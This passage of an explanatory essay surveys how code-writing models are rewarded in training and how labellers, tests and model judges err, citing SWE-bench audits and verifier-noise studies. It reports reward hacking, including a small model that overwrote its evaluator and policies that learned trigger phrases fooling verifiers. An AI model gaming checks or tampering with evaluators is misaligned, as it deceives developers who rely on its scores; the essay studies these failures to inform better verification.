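B's comments add nothing to the reward here, which is an improvement on a reward model that has learned to score them highly. But with the single test, training still makes the bug more likely, because the test's author, like the labellers, overlooked lists of even length. The author's oversight affects the reward for every answer the policy writes to that prompt, whereas a labeller's affects only one label.

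*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models. Developers have extended it from mathematics and code to fields such as medicine and writing, where a model judge often grades answers against written criteria. The survey doesn't estimate how much of a typical model's training still depends on human labels, but developers were still using them in 2025, when Nvidia published its dataset of human code comparisons and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. Tests can't show which of two working programs is easier to read, whether a web page is pleasant to use, or whether a feature is what the user needed. For these qualities, developers still need human judgement or a model that imitates it.

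### Two audits of SWE-bench

The best-documented faults in tests come from benchmarks, which developers use to evaluate models rather than to train them. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and it kept 500.

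OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- *Narrow tests* (35.5%) demand details of one particular solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails.
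- *Wide tests* (18.8%) check for things the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- *Other faults* (5.1%) didn't fit either category.

The audited tasks were the ones most likely to have such faults, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. The selection also made overly lenient tests hard to find, because o3 would usually pass a task with very weak tests.

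OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and two separate reviews examined those tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the tasks and ran tests, then a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were classed as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were classed as broken. If the filter missed no broken tasks, the share of public tasks that are broken is 27.4% by the first review and 34.1% by the second.

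The engineers in this audit also judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. People checking tests may find it easier to notice that a test rejects good code than to imagine the bad code it would accept. A deliberate search for such code finds more of it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker allowed several attempts per task found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

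A training set built from old bug fixes in the same way would presumably have similar faults. If a narrow test rejects all the policy's answers, the task is merely wasted. But if the test accepts only answers that use a name that the task doesn't mention, training rewards the policy for guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI saw signs that GPT-5.2 remembered such details when it solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

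### What maintainers reject

A code change can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares test results with maintainers' decisions. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers could accept a change or ask for revisions.

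The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of these changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Training a policy only on test results does nothing to discourage that second kind of problem. It isn't always clear whether a maintainer rejected a change because of a fault or because of taste, but judging by the 68%, taste seems to play a considerable part.

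The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them the changes had passed tests.

In a small additional check, METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid changes for only one of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two teams counted different things. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model often failed and counted those whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted tasks whose tests had rejected an acceptable one among a handful of actual attempts.

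### Training with a faulty verifier

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, with probability $\rho^+$, or reject a right one, with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is then $\rho^+$ for wrong answers and $1-\rho^-$ for right ones, and the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this number to predict what training does if the errors are random. When $J$ is positive, the model still improves, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, as with labels whose two error rates add up to one. When $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. Experiments with unit tests broadly matched these predictions, but accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most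 were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed some test results. In one version, they reversed every result in some groups of answers to the same prompt. Without errors, the average score late in training was 89.0%. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. Scores fell substantially at 40%.

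Reversing the results for individual answers seemed to do more damage. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% without errors, though this comparison includes only two runs with errors. The advantage formula may explain why. If all eight answers are correct and the verifier reverses all eight results, the rewards are still equal, so they don't change the policy. If it reverses only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and training pushes the policy away from a correct program.

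Real tests repeat the same mistakes. The test with [3,1,2] accepts B on every attempt, and Plesner and colleagues point out that their experiments with reversed results don't cover such persistent blind spots. Zhang studied these in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a separate set of about 105 per task, keeping everything else the same.

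The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 48% were wrong, so failing the larger set didn't always mean a program had a bug. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely according to the statistical analysis. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

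This result doesn't necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which a reward based on two simple tests produced programs that fooled people. Zhang didn't test whether people could still find the bugs. The weaknesses in Zhang's tests may also have differed from task to task, so that exploiting one didn't help with the next, whereas Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest tests for every problem. Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly, so a stronger policy might still learn to look for gaps in the tests.

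A verifier weakness that the policy can exploit on every prompt can ruin training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such weaknesses into the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct verifier. When it accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The overall error rate doesn't predict these outcomes, because an error that is rare at the start becomes common once the policy learns to trigger it. The study didn't cover code, but a policy that can change its tests poses a similar danger there. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

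### Models as judges

A model judge doesn't need tests and can assess readability and explanations as well as correctness. But unless it can run the code, it has to work out what a program does by reading it, as a labeller does. In CodePrefBench, the best models of 2024 were worse than developers at recognising correct programs but better at recognising insecure ones.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested model judges on 310 difficult programming problems from APPS. The judges compared a correct solution from the dataset with one by GPT-4 that had failed the tests. Without tools, they chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

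Style probably explains much of this. In every pair, the correct program came from the dataset and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which may prefer code that resembles their own. If GPT-4 had written the correct programs and the wrong ones had come from the dataset, the same preference would have given the judges a score well above 50%. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often model judges misjudge code in general, but it shows how easily a preference for a style can outweigh correctness when the judge can't tell which program works. Labellers make the same systematic error when they choose B for its comments.

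Findeis and colleagues then let the judges check programs by running them. Their system first asks a model whether running code would help. If so, a second step writes tests for each program separately, runs them and reports a conclusion, and a final step uses both reports to choose between the programs. This raised accuracy to about 71% or 72%, even with GPT-3.5, a weak judge that had scored 31%. Giving GPT-4o similar tools without these fixed steps didn't noticeably help. On easy programs, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the system lowered accuracy by up to nine points, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors.

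All of these models are now old. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer judge, SWE-Judge, which uses Claude Opus 4.5 to read a change to a project, run it and interpret the output. People reviewed 371 cases in which SWE-Judge and conventional test scripts disagreed, and they sided with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of them. In the 93 cases that involved fixing code, they sided with it 94.6% of the time. The scripts had been too strict in 36% of their failures and too lenient in 27%, and in 33% the process of running them had broken down.

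The team that built the judge produced these figures. The sample contains only disagreements, so the figures don't count bugs that both methods missed. SWE-Judge also had the project's official fix, which a labeller rarely gets. When Guan and colleagues withheld the fix, the scores that SWE-Judge gave based on reading the code rose by 18.4 points, apparently because it overlooked many faults without a correct solution for comparison.

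When a judge's verdict becomes the reward, the policy can also learn what the judge wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that approved answers consisting of a single colon. In another case, 94% of the policy's outputs by the end of training were just the words "Thought Process:". Even a labeller who knew nothing about the subject would reject that answer.

### What a combination can catch

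People, tests and model judges therefore tend to go wrong in different ways:

| | People | Tests | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they miss | faults that take special knowledge or an unusual input to find | anything the author didn't test for | faults that appear only when the code runs, if they can't run it |
| Good code they may reject | plain code next to a tidier program | solutions that differ from the expected one | code in an unfamiliar style |
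| What training can exploit | comments, length, a confident tone | gaps in the tests, or access to the test files | style and certain fixed phrases |

Automatic checkers also make different kinds of errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a common pattern in which model judges accept too many wrong answers and rule-based checkers reject too many right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of right ones. Tests for code often accept wrong programs, but they can also be too strict, as SWE-bench shows.

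Suppose a set of tests accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones, while a judge accepts 30% and rejects 15%. If their errors are independent, a developer who combines them gets these rates:

| Rule | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Both must accept | 6% | 23.5% | 0.705 |
| Either may accept | 44% | 1.5% | 0.545 |

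Requiring both hardly changes $J$, but it removes most of the wrongful acceptances, which are the errors a policy can learn to exploit. It also leaves more than a fifth of correct programs with no reward. When a rule-based checker is too strict but almost never accepts a wrong answer, it is better to have a model re-examine only the answers the checker rejects.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the tests and the judge make errors independently. A judge that sees the tests pass may stop looking for bugs, and one that writes its own tests may choose the same obvious inputs as the original test author. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Training can also change the error rates, because the policy may learn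 to write more programs like the 6% of wrong ones that get past both the tests and the judge.

A developer can look for gaps in the tests before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and flagged the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with many flagged programs later produced most of the wrongly rewarded code, with a correlation of 0.80. This check requires a second, better set of tests, at least for a sample of tasks. Writing those tests may be a good use of people's time, because one good test can correct thousands of rewards.

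People also still have to decide which results the tests should check for. If the user wanted the result of `median_high`, tests for the ordinary median will not show that B was the right answer, however many there are.
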